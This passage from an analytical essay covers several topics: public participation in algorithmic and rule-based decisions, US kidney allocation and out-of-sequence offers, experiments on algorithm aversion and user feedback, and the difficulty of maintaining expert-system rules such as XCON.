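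Later work has mostly used the method without testing its effect. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes the project as having reallocated donations to poorer communities, although the 2019 results came from a simulation. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests combining models from many contributors with the same voting step, but does not build any collective governance. In *Current Projects*, the UT Austin group lists further work with an international food-rescue organisation. A field trial would be most useful if it measured trust among organisations that had no part in the design.

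### Kidneys and the public rule

The United States has allocated donated kidneys by a published formula for decades. When a kidney becomes available, a computer produces a "match run", a list of compatible patients ranked by priority class and by points, such as one point for each year of waiting. The regional organ procurement organisation that recovers the kidney must then offer it in list order until a transplant hospital accepts it for a patient. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the formula through committees of doctors, patients and others, and publishes drafts for comment.

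David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a long revision of the rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the 2000s, an expert committee considered ranking patients largely by how many years of life a transplant was expected to add. This would have saved more years of life in total and given fewer kidneys to older people. At a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, Clive Grawe, a patient, argued against the idea on behalf of people like himself, and the committee eventually dropped it. The system that began in 2014 reserves the fifth of kidneys expected to last longest mainly for the fifth of patients expected to live longest after a transplant, and it ranks most other patients mainly by waiting time. It also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped patients, many of them Black, whose doctors had been slow to put them on the list.

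Besides participation, Robinson credits the planners for publishing their reasoning, an independent research body for simulating the effects of each draft before anyone voted, and analysts for checking the results afterwards. The simulations made it possible for patients to argue about who would gain and lose. He also notes that the process took about ten years and that the professionals kept considerable influence. Grawe's argument changed the outcome partly because it raised a question of values on which the doctors had no special authority.

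Despite open procedures, the 2014 rules used an index of kidney quality that scored kidneys from Black donors as riskier. The OPTN did not change the formula until 31 October 2024, in a revision that its Minority Affairs Committee sponsored (OPTN, 2025). The revision removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the calculation (*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, 2026).

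A second racial adjustment had affected when patients could start waiting. Black Enterprise's *Restorative Justice Effort Addresses Long Delays In Kidney Transplants For Black Patients* (2026) explains that a common formula made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed their referral for a transplant. After dropping that formula, the OPTN required hospitals to check their records and credit patients with the lost time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) summarises a study that found 21,119 corrections, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Transplants for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, and the researchers found no significant change for other patients. The study had no randomised comparison, so other events at the time might explain part of the rise.

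A benefits agency may learn more from these two corrections than from the Dallas meeting. Both faults remained after ten years of comment. A standing committee responsible for one group's interests later got at least one of them removed, which is an argument for permanent seats rather than a single large consultation.

### Offers outside the list

The public formula decides who gets a kidney only if people follow it. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* describes cases where a procurement organisation skips patients on the match run and offers the organ to someone further down, in a way OPTN policy doesn't allow. Staff enter a code for the reason, such as the donor's medical urgency or an attempt to place the organ faster.

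Several sources give figures for how often this happens, but they measure slightly different things. Wilkerson (2025), who chairs the OPTN group working on the problem, gives annual rates in *AOOS Workgroup Update*. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives a monthly rate from a federal dashboard. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the OPTN, compares the 55 procurement organisations in its *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*.

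| Period | Organs | Share out of sequence | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | All | about 1% | National rate | Wilkerson |
| 2024 | All | about 18% | National rate | Wilkerson |
| June 2025 | All | 15.2% | National rate for one month | Becker's Hospital Review |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | All | 15.5% | Median of procurement organisations | HRSA |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | Kidneys | 18.5% | Median of procurement organisations | HRSA |

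The last two rows are medians, which give small and large procurement organisations equal weight, so they aren't national rates. In April 2026 the OPTN's board heard that such allocations had fallen since 2025, but the summary in OPTN (2026) gives no percentage. The older figures may be too low, because *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* argues that irregular coding has hidden some cases.

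Procurement staff have a serious defence for departing from the list. A kidney deteriorates outside the body, and if many hospitals turn it down, it may become unusable before staff reach the end of the list. Offering it quickly to a hospital known to accept difficult kidneys could save it. The OPTN replies that the share of unused organs rose during the same years. That doesn't refute the defence, because even more organs might have gone unused if staff had kept to the list.

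The timing of the skipping is stronger evidence against it. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that the median position at which staff left the kidney list moved from 393 to 28. A kidney that 27 patients' doctors have declined may be hard to place, but that is much less certain than after 392 refusals. In an interview with HCPLive, Yu doubted that organ quality was driving these decisions, since concerns about the organ or the donor did not dominate the recorded reasons for refusal. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) reports that a national study found socioeconomic disparities in who received such kidneys.

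By 2024 and 2025, staff were setting aside the publicly agreed order in roughly one allocation in six. The patients and doctors who had argued over the points had no part in those decisions. In the terms used for the heating supplement, many separate case decisions that the public couldn't see had undone participation in rule review. Wilkerson writes that the match run depends on patients' trust that it treats them fairly. He gives no measure of that trust, but a patient who learned about the skipping would have good reason to trust the list less, even if its points are fair.

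Staff may still need some discretion. The number of exceptions suggests that the formula works poorly for kidneys that are hard to place, and procurement staff, who use it every day, probably knew this early. Wilkerson's group has drafted criteria for identifying such kidneys and a faster route for placing them. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says that the group's work will go out for public comment. If the route becomes policy, a practice that developed out of public view would become a rule that patients can read and dispute.

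Officials can also overrule representatives. In a letter about lung allocation, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complains that officials appear to have overridden the unanimous advice of the OPTN's lung committee, which includes community representatives as well as doctors. According to the board summary in OPTN (2026), an emergency change to lung allocation was already under way that same month, with public comment to follow within six months. An emergency may justify that order, but the public is then commenting on a rule already in force.

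### Users who helped design a system and didn't use it

M. Lynne Markus and Mark Keil describe a different kind of failure in *If We Build It, They Will Come* (1994). A manufacturer sold computers in thousands of combinations, and its sales representatives often sold sets of parts that didn't work together. The company built an expert system to help them put together orders by checking each one against rules about which parts were compatible. Sales representatives helped design the system, and the developers improved its features and screens in response to users' feedback, but most representatives still didn't use it.

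Markus and Keil found the reasons in the representatives' work, and a better screen couldn't change them. The company paid representatives for selling, while other departments bore most of the cost of a faulty order. The software was also separate from the system that produced price quotations, so checking an order meant extra work before the customer could see a price.

The case suggests that consulting the daily operators is not enough. The representatives could say what was wrong with the software, but they had no power over their own commission or the quotation system. The managers who did have that power should have taken part too. The case also shows that trust and reliance are different, since a representative might have fully believed that the rules were right and still have had no reason to run them.

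A similar problem may add to the difficulties with kidneys. The American Society of Nephrology points out that regulators judge transplant programmes largely on survival after one year, so some programmes may turn down organs that would help a particular patient. Changing the points would not remove that incentive.

*The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (He and King, 2008) combined 82 empirical studies and concluded that participation is "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". The effects were larger on attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. If "moderately" means a correlation of about 0.3, as it usually does in psychology, participation would account for at most about 9% of the variation in outcomes.

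Users who take part tend to think better of a system, but the evidence that the work then goes better is weaker. This difference fits the distinction between trust and trustworthiness fairly well. Some of the studies probably measured both participation and satisfaction by asking the same people, which would inflate the link between them. Managers may also invite people who already like the project, so participation may not be the cause of their satisfaction.

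Harris and Weistroffer were more positive, judging participation critical to a system's success after looking at fourteen later studies. *A Critical Review of the Role of User Participation in IS Success* starts from the view that the relationship remains unclear, and draws on 46 studies to explain why results have been mixed. The modest estimate from He and King is safer to plan with because their sample is larger. In this literature, "users" generally means operators. *Involving End Users to Mitigate Risk in IS Development Projects* quotes a standard definition of user participation as participation by "representatives of the target user group". A claimant who receives a refusal letter isn't a user in that sense, so the estimate is weak evidence about her.

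### Is the panel only for show?

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano accuse many participatory projects of "participation-washing". An organisation takes people's ideas and unpaid work, then uses their involvement to make a system look legitimate, while the same people as before make the important decisions. Sloane and her colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warn against presenting one as another. For instance, labelling data for a company is work, and doesn't give the labeller any say over the product.

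The charge applies fully to the sham heating panel and partly to the food-rescue project, where researchers picked the factors, employees held nearly half the votes, and the people who ate the food were absent. But the project paid its participants $10 an hour and counted each person's model automatically, so nobody could quietly drop a volunteer's inconvenient ranking after the meeting.

One response is to set a minimum standard for calling a project participatory. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a survey of participatory AI projects, includes a project only if documents show a mechanism through which affected people, their representatives or frontline staff can influence decisions about it. Outsiders can check the documents, but a documented mechanism may still have little effect.

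Another reply is that participation comes in degrees. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) uses a scale that runs from consultation, where organisers ask for preferences, through inclusion and collaboration to ownership, where participants shape the whole process. Consultation becomes dishonest when the organiser describes it as something further up the scale. Critics can fairly answer that organisations have every reason to stop at consultation, because they give up no power by doing so.

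A third reply is that refusing to hold a flawed consultation doesn't give power to the people left out. If 412 Food Rescue had waited until it could reach every client, dispatchers would have gone on deciding out of habit who got the food. This is a good argument for starting with an incomplete group, provided the organiser says who is missing, but not for leaving the group incomplete in the following years.

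A more demanding test is whether participants have ever stopped something the organisers wanted. In the kidney revision, the experts who favoured ranking by added years of life had to give it up. If a panel has agreed with the agency on every point for five years, the drafts may simply have been good, but the way the agency picked the members may also explain the agreement. The heating agency could reduce that suspicion by letting a pensioners' association fill some of the ten seats with people the agency can't dismiss.

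## Letting users adjust results and report errors

Only ten people can sit on the heating panel, but the agency may employ several hundred caseworkers. It can give each of them a smaller role by letting them adjust the system's results or report its mistakes. Experimenters have tried both, mostly with statistical models. People use a forecasting model more often when they can adjust its output. Reporting errors may work differently, since Honeycutt and colleagues found lower trust among people who corrected a face detector.

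### Why people turn down better advice

Algorithm aversion occurs when people turn down a better-performing algorithm. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe also describe "softer" forms, in which people prefer humans in the abstract without clear evidence about who performs better. The causes they list include a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by algorithms, and a belief that some human experts know things an algorithm doesn't.

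Letting people adjust results could satisfy their desire for control. It could also reassure a caseworker who thinks she has information the program lacks, but it would do little for someone who objects in principle to automating decisions on claims.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, builds on their 2015 finding that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have also seen that its mistakes are smaller than those humans make. Participants in that research thought algorithms were better at weighing information consistently and humans were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people mainly dislike being unable to step in when they think the algorithm has got a case wrong. For example, a caseworker might accept that the heating rules are right in 98 claims out of 100 but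 still hate having to send a refusal to a pensioner whose house burned down.

Not everyone has this aversion. *Algorithmic Appreciation or Aversion* (2023) reports three preregistered tasks in which 451 participants generally leaned towards algorithmic advice and avoided it only in some circumstances. According to *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), researchers now dispute the idea that people are averse to algorithms by default. An agency should therefore find out whether its caseworkers distrust the rules before giving them new powers to build trust.

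### Forecasts that people could adjust

A working paper by Dietvorst and colleagues describes four studies. In the first three, participants made 20 forecasts and earned a bonus for accuracy. They learned that a statistical model could make the same forecasts from the same information, and how large its average error was. Before starting, most of them had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. The researchers varied what people who chose the model's forecasts could do with them.

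| Study | Participants | Task | Largest bonus | Model's average error | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 288, in a university laboratory | Predict pupils' percentiles on a maths test | $5.00 | 17.5 percentiles | 32% | 76% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles; 73% if they could replace any 10 of the 20 |
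| **2** | 1,040, online | Rank US states by number of departing air passengers | $0.60 | 4.3 ranks | 47% | 75% if they could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks; 77% if they could replace any 10 of the 20 |
| **3** | 816, online | Same as study 1 | $0.50 | 17.5 percentiles | 47% | 71% with a limit of 10 percentiles; 71% with a limit of 5; 68% with a limit of 2 |

The most surprising result is from Study 3, where cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. Yet an adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5. The bonus fell by ten cents for every 5 percentiles of average error, so even someone who moved every forecast in the right direction would have gained less than half a step. Participants also didn't use all the adjustment they were allowed. They moved the forecasts by an average of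 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5 and 1.3 when it was 2.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the journal version, which presents three studies instead of four, interprets this in its abstract as a desire for some control over the result rather than more control. The size of the limit may still matter at some point, since nobody tested 1 percentile or 20. This supports the control argument for participation, but it is also slightly worrying. If people respond to having any say and hardly notice how much, an agency could win them over by giving them a power that changes almost nothing.

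Letting participants adjust the model's forecasts generally improved accuracy. In studies 1 and 3, participants with this option made smaller errors on average than those who had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all. This was because more of those who could adjust the forecasts chose to use the model, not because they were better forecasters.

The results of Study 2 were less clear. People who could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks did slightly better than the take-it-or-leave-it group, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who could replace ten forecasts outright did no better, although 77% of them had chosen the model. They made larger changes, many of them bad. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the size of each adjustment rather than the number.

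That advice is hard to apply to a rule with a yes-or-no result. The agency could let caseworkers raise or lower a payment by €2, but it can't let them adjust a refusal by a small amount. Overturning a refusal replaces the result, so the closest comparison is with the people who could replace ten forecasts, whose accuracy didn't reliably improve.

However, the participants saw only the facts about each pupil that the model used. A caseworker who has read a letter about a fire has information that the program lacks, so her override may well be better than the program's answer. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 field study by Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos of experts who adjusted algorithmic forecasts in supply-chain companies. The experts' large adjustments reduced error, but their small ones didn't help. A tight limit on the size of adjustments would therefore have blocked the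 useful ones.

### More use without more confidence

Choosing the model in these studies shows reliance rather than trust. A person who doubts the model may still choose it if she can adjust its forecasts, because she prefers a mix of its judgement and her own to the model alone. More people used the model when they could adjust it, but when Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in studies 1 to 3 how confident they were in the model's forecasts, they found no interesting differences between the groups.

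Study 4 looked at what happens after people have worked with a model. The 818 online participants first made ten forecasts in the pupil task. Half of the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and the last quarter could change the forecasts freely. Participants then rated the process, learned their average error and earnings, rated the options for a second round, and chose how to make ten more forecasts.

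People who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process from the start, although their confidence in how well it had performed was not significantly higher. After people learned about their errors, satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among those who had had to use the model unchanged, even though their forecasts had been slightly more accurate than those of the other groups. In the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust forecasts chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not.

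This is useful to a company with a good forecasting model, because people kept using the best tool available after seeing it err. But the same tolerance would hurt the heating agency in the spring when the tax office starts sending gross income. The agency would then need its caseworkers to lose confidence in the income test, and people whose satisfaction barely responds to bad results might be slow to report the problem. In Lee and See's terms, the power to adjust results may make trust steadier by making it less well calibrated.

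At the end of study 4, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round also had more confidence in the model than in their own forecasts, while those who hadn't been able to adjust them had more confidence in their own. This is the paper's best evidence that adjusting changes people's attitude towards the model as well as their use of it, but it has two weaknesses. Participants answered the confidence questions after the second round, in which they had chosen their own method, so the groups by then differed in more than what the researchers had assigned. Also, people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they may have overrated themselves simply because they had less practice at a hard task. Dietvorst and colleagues partly recognise this possibility.

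### Replications and the few reports from the field

Other experiments support the basic result. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, replicated it with 280 online participants who predicted hourly bike rentals for a bonus of up to £5. Of those who could move the model's prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't change it. In an economic experiment, *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also found that aversion falls significantly when people can change the results, even by a few per cent.

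Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show people how the model works. This matters for rule-based systems, since an official can usually show the rule to anyone who asks. Their model adds up separate contributions from six factors, such as temperature and time of day:

*predicted rentals = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₆(x₆)*

Here β₀ is a starting number, each *x* is one factor, and each *f* is a curve showing how many bikes that factor adds or takes away. A points score works the same way, except that the points usually go up in steps instead of along a curve. About half the participants saw plots of all six curves. Of those who then had to choose, 63.9% used the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no plots. The difference was not statistically significant.

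This is weak evidence against openness, because the participants saw the plots only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them. Plots for the whole model also don't explain a particular prediction, whereas a refusal letter can give a specific reason, such as the claimant being €500 over the savings limit. Still, Bohlen and colleagues cite earlier work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who also found that people weren't necessarily more likely to follow a simple, readable model than a complex, opaque one. An agency shouldn't assume that caseworkers will rely on its rules just because they can read them.

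The bike study also shows that letting people choose can make predictions less accurate. The model's average error was about 80 bikes. The average error was 128 among people who couldn't adjust the predictions (many of whom ignored the model), 110 among those who could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 among those who could change them freely. All three groups would probably have done better on average by submitting the model's number every time. But 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions, so some people can combine a model's advice with their own judgement and do better than either alone.

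Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a smaller effect on uptake and a worse effect on accuracy. Their 292 participants chose between getting a prediction from an algorithm and getting one from an equally accurate participant. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust its recommendation afterwards. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, and letting them adjust recommendations made the final decisions less accurate.

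The increase of 7 points is much smaller than the 21 to 44 points in the first three studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. One likely reason is that Sele and Chugunova's participants could turn to a stranger instead of the algorithm, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could rely on themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement. Caseworkers are very confident in theirs, often with reason, so the larger figures may better predict how they would react. A claimant can't decide her own claim, so the choice between an algorithm and a stranger is closer to her situation.

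*Interaction Context is Key* combines 89 measured effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, which means the average person with an intervention would score higher than about 59% of people without one. Changes to the interaction environment were the most effective category, with an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that share to about 71%. This category includes other changes besides letting users adjust results.

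There is much less evidence from workplaces. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, two of Dietvorst's co-authors recall schools that received a model as advice they were free to change. Staff were a little sceptical and relied on it only partly at first, but over time they came to use it almost unchanged. This fits study 4, where being able to adjust the model made people more willing to use it unaltered later. But this is only an anecdote, and staff may stop changing a model's results because they have learned that it is good or because checking it has become tedious.

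### Choosing how the model works

Adjusting a result leaves the model as it was. Two researchers, Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova, asked whether people would use a model more if they had a say in how it was built. In Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, they call the power to appeal or modify a model's predictions outcome control, and the power to influence its development process control. (Thibaut and Walker used "process control" for something else, the chance to voice one's concerns in a dispute.)

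The fuller paper, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, tested two kinds of process control. Some participants could choose the training algorithm, the procedure that turns past data into a model. Others could change the input factors, the facts the model uses. Choosing the training algorithm reduced aversion, but changing the input factors did not. Participants with both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than those with only one.

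These results don't obviously match how much real influence participants had. Someone who removes a factor from a model of pupils' test scores knows roughly what she has changed, while few people recruited online could say how two training algorithms would treat a pupil differently. Yet choosing the algorithm had the effect. Making that choice may have worked rather like picking one's own lottery ticket in Langer's experiment. Or participants may have taken a choice between two expert methods as a sign of quality, while those who changed the inputs may have worried that they had spoiled the model. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and changing the inputs may also have had an effect that was too small to detect.

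Cheng and Chouldechova also tried to repeat the original finding on outcome control with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They confirmed it only partly, and they discuss how hard it is to reproduce such studies with online workers. Together with the clearer results on bike rentals, this suggests that the effect is real but varies with the people and the setting, so it would be unwise to promise an agency the 44-point increase from the first laboratory study.

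Some older evidence on process control is more encouraging. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes Parra and Brusilovsky's 2015 study of a system that recommends academic papers. People who could change the weights behind the recommendations found the same recommendations more relevant, and tended to accept some immediately after making a change. This could be the ownership effect again. Honeycutt and colleagues warn that in studies of this kind it is often unclear whether people liked having control or the better results it produced. They also cite several studies in which more control required more mental effort, so people engaged with the system less.

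### Correcting a machine's mistakes

Reporting an error is a different experience from adjusting a forecast because the user knows that the program is wrong, as when a caseworker sees that it has recorded €1,560 for a man who earns €1,300. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants didn't know whether they were right when they moved a pupil from the 60th percentile to the 55th.

In a 2020 study, Honeycutt and colleagues showed 153 participants 90 photographs in which a face detector had supposedly drawn a box around each face. Eighteen photographs contained a mistake, either a missed face or a box around something else. All participants said whether each result was right or wrong. One group also had to delete the wrong boxes and draw the missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections, and had them wait 45 seconds between rounds for an "update".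 In reality, the researchers had prepared every result by hand, and participants could not change the results.

The researchers measured trust by asking people how much they agreed that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that what it does is easy to follow. Correcting the boxes lowered trust modestly, accounting for about 5% of its variation. People who corrected them also thought the system was less accurate. They were more inclined to believe the system was using their corrections when it seemed to improve than when it stayed the same, but the researchers found no matching rise in trust.

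The people who repaired boxes also believed that the system was learning, so the two groups differed in two ways. The 2026 paper separates these. Its first experiment had four groups, one for each combination of feedback and explanation. Participants either only marked results as right or wrong or also repaired them, and they were told either that the system would update or that researchers would just keep the answers for quality control. The system was right 80% of the time throughout. Two further experiments replaced the photographs with textbook passages, which a program had to classify as history or computer science.

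| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect on the trust scale | How accuracy seemed to change, though it stayed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: faces** | 107 online workers | Marking errors, or repairing them too; told of updates, or not | None detected | Fell |
| **2: texts in a fixed order** | 144 online workers | No feedback; correcting the subject; also choosing the most relevant words | None detected | Rose |
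| **3: texts in varied order** | 94 university students | Same as experiment 2 | None detected | Rose |

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, feedback on objective errors lowered people's trust in the system and their perception of its accuracy. Experiment 1 doesn't support this. Neither the kind of feedback nor the explanation made a significant difference on the trust scale, and the difference in estimated accuracy fell just short of significance. The only significant effect of repairing the boxes was that people thought the system had got worse over the three rounds, and that effect was barely significant. The evidence for lower trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

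Experiment 1 also isn't a fully independent check of that earlier result. Honeycutt and colleagues reused answers collected for the 2020 paper for two of the four groups and recruited new people only for the other two. Each side of every comparison they report combines one old group and one new group, so the difference in dates shouldn't distort the results much. But half the data come from the study that found an effect, and the combined data show none on the trust scale, which should lower confidence in the effect.

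If correcting errors really reduces trust by as much as it did in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would miss the effect about one time in three, so confidence in that effect shouldn't drop to zero. The experiment was also a rather weak test of whether it matters that people think the system is learning. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, people who had been told of updates gave an average answer of 4.71 on a scale of 1 to 7, only a little above neutral. People who half believe a story about updates may not react as they would to a real update.

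### Do matters of opinion make the difference?

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the results depend on whether feedback is objective or subjective. Whether a region of a photograph contains a face is a matter of fact, so correcting the system means fixing its mistakes. But people can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history. In the researchers' view, choosing those words feels to people like teaching the system to think as they do, and doesn't lower trust. The researchers add that most studies with favourable results gave people control over matters of preference.

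None of the three experiments in the 2026 paper found an effect on the trust scale, so there is little difference in trust between the photographs and the texts to explain. The idea does have to explain the 2020 result and why accuracy seemed to fall with photographs and rise with texts.

The text experiments differed from the face-detection experiments in several ways. They had 15 items per round instead of 30, and participants had to read text instead of looking at images. Participants also saw the five words that had most influenced each classification, an explanation that a box around a face doesn't provide. Any of these differences could have made people think the program was improving. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control subjectivity directly and that the explanations may have contributed.

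One result from the text experiments also fits poorly with the idea that objective corrections reduce trust. One group only corrected the program's choice of subject and rated its words, without choosing new words. Each passage came from either a history book or a computer-science book, so correcting the subject was an objective correction. Yet in both experiments, the researchers did not find that this group trusted the program less than the group that gave no feedback.

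Effort may be a better explanation. Deleting a box and drawing a new one takes longer than changing "history" to "computer science", and it keeps the mistake in view. This would fit the researchers' suggestion in 2020 that correcting errors makes them easier to remember. But choosing and ordering words also takes effort, and it had no effect, so effort can't fully explain the results.

A better-controlled test would show everyone the same photographs and ask some people to mark every face and others to mark the face that matters most to the picture. Both tasks involve drawing boxes, but only the second is a matter of opinion.

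The heating rules prompt both sorts of feedback. Whether a man earns €1,300 or €1,560 is a fact, but people can disagree about whether insurance money for a burned house should count as savings. If the subjectivity explanation is right, reporting wrong incomes will somewhat reduce trust in the agency, while discussing the savings condition will not. The agency should still collect reports of wrong incomes, because they expose faults it can repair. But it could make reporting quicker, for instance by letting a caseworker flag a wrong figure without re-entering the whole claim.

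Some loss of trust would also be justified. A caseworker who has corrected 200 incomes in a month has learned that the tax office's data contains many errors. In the 2020 experiment, the people who made corrections had no such reason to trust the system less than the other group did, because both groups had seen the same number of errors.

Two features of these experiments limit what an agency can learn from them. First, participants had to give feedback on every item, whereas caseworkers and claimants usually report an error only when one bothers them. People who choose to report may already distrust the system, in which case a survey that compares them with everyone else will make reporting look more harmful to trust than it is. Second, participants never improved the system, because their feedback never changed it. A caseworker who reports the gross-income fault and sees it repaired the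 following week may react differently.

### From single results to the rule

In the heating system, the kinds of control from these experiments might look like this:

| Kind of control | Example in the heating system | Closest experiments | Claims it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adjust a result within a limit** | A caseworker may raise or lower a payment by €2 | Dietvorst and colleagues; Bohlen and colleagues | One |
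| **Replace some results** | A caseworker may overturn ten refusals a month | Dietvorst and colleagues, studies 1 and 2 | One at a time |
| **Correct an obvious error** | A caseworker enters the right income | Honeycutt and colleagues | One, unless somebody also repairs the data feed |
| **Choose the inputs** | A panel decides whether savings should count at all | Cheng and Chouldechova | All later claims |
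| **Choose the method** | A panel decides between fixed limits and a points score | Cheng and Chouldechova | All later claims |

The last two rows come closest to rule maintenance, because the user's choice affects every later result. Most of the evidence for them comes from one research project, in which only one of the two kinds of choice worked. The many experiments on adjusting results concern case review. They are a fair guide to whether caseworkers will use a system they can override, but a poor one to whether anyone will trust rules that a panel has rewritten.

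Even Cheng and Chouldechova's experiment differs considerably from maintenance. Its participants chose once how a model should be built and then decided whether to use it. A panel member sees a rule fail, proposes a change and may later find that the change caused a new problem. She also makes rules for other people. Someone who drops savings from a forecasting model may lose part of her own bonus, but a panel that drops the savings condition spends public money and changes the position of thousands of households.

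Changing the inputs might have a stronger effect with written rules than with a learned model. When someone removes a factor from a learned model, training adjusts the weights of all the others, so the person can't easily tell what the change has done. If a panel removes the savings condition from a written rule, any member can work out that the 71-year-old with €10,500 will now get her €60. People may care more about a choice whose consequences they can follow. These studies didn't test this, but an agency could do so cheaply by asking caseworkers to choose between two draft conditions and giving only some of them worked examples.

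The study 4 results also suggest that allowing overrides could make it harder for an agency to improve its rules. People who could adjust the forecasts were more content with a process that kept making errors. Likewise, a caseworker who can grant €60 by hand whenever a fire victim applies may feel less need to ask for a change to the savings condition.

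## Writing and revising rules without breaking old ones

Suppose a caseworker does ask for the change, and the agency agrees that insurance money for a burned house shouldn't count as savings. Somebody still has to write the amendment. A programmer in a hurry might add this rule:

> IF an insurer has paid the claimant in the past year, THEN set savings to €0.

The pensioner now gets her €60, but so does a man with €200,000 in the bank whose insurer paid him €300 for a stolen bicycle. The new condition covers the fire victim, but also many people the programmer didn't have in mind.

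The amendment can also cause errors in rules that the programmer never opened. Suppose another rule pays a €500 hardship grant to anyone with savings below €1,000. That rule uses the same savings figure, which the amendment has set to zero, so the pensioner with €80,000 in her account gets the grant too. The agency may later find the mistake and ask for the money back.

Anyone who invites caseworkers or claimants to change rules has to deal with this problem.

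### Half the rules in a year

The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had this problem on a much larger scale. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) describes the program DEC later called XCON. The program took a customer's order for a computer, worked out which parts to add or replace to make the order complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's manufacturing staff had used it regularly since January 1980.

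XCON began with about 750 rules. After seven years it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to Soloway's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987). That is roughly twelve changed rules every working day. Wright (1993) cites a similar DEC estimate, that 40 to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year, and considers the most serious drawback of the approach to be the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid.

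With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs might affect each other. Most don't, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. The way these programs choose rules makes this harder. At each step, the program finds every rule whose conditions hold and uses a general policy, such as preferring the most specific rule, to choose which one to run. That rule changes stored facts, and the program checks the rules again. A new rule can therefore run instead of an old one in a situation that its author never considered.

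*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* proposes replacing the general policy with explicit control of rule order, so that maintainers can more easily predict which rule will run. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

Soloway also reports that XCON performed satisfactorily while it was becoming harder and harder to change. Most users can judge a system only by its results, so they would have had no reason to trust XCON less. Only the maintainers were in a position to know that each change carried more risk than the last.

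XCON's history also suggests that participating in maintenance is hard. DEC found that it needed people trained in expert-system programming to correct and extend the program that university researchers had designed. An engineer who knew which cable fitted which cabinet could report a mistake to them but could hardly fix it herself.

### Why good reasons make bad rules

GARVAN-ES1, a much smaller system that interpreted thyroid blood tests, also became difficult to maintain. It had been in routine use since 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It eventually had some 650 rules for sixty diagnoses.

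Compton and Jansen attribute the difficulty to how experts explain their decisions. In their view, experts justify why a decision is correct and never report how they reached it. The justification depends on the context in which someone asks for it.

Suppose someone asks a pathologist why she thinks a patient's thyroid is underactive. She says that the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) is high, because the body makes more TSH when the thyroid produces too little hormone. Her answer distinguishes the patient from a healthy one, but not from one who already takes replacement hormone at too low a dose, whose TSH is also high. A programmer who turns her answer into a general rule removes the context that made it adequate.

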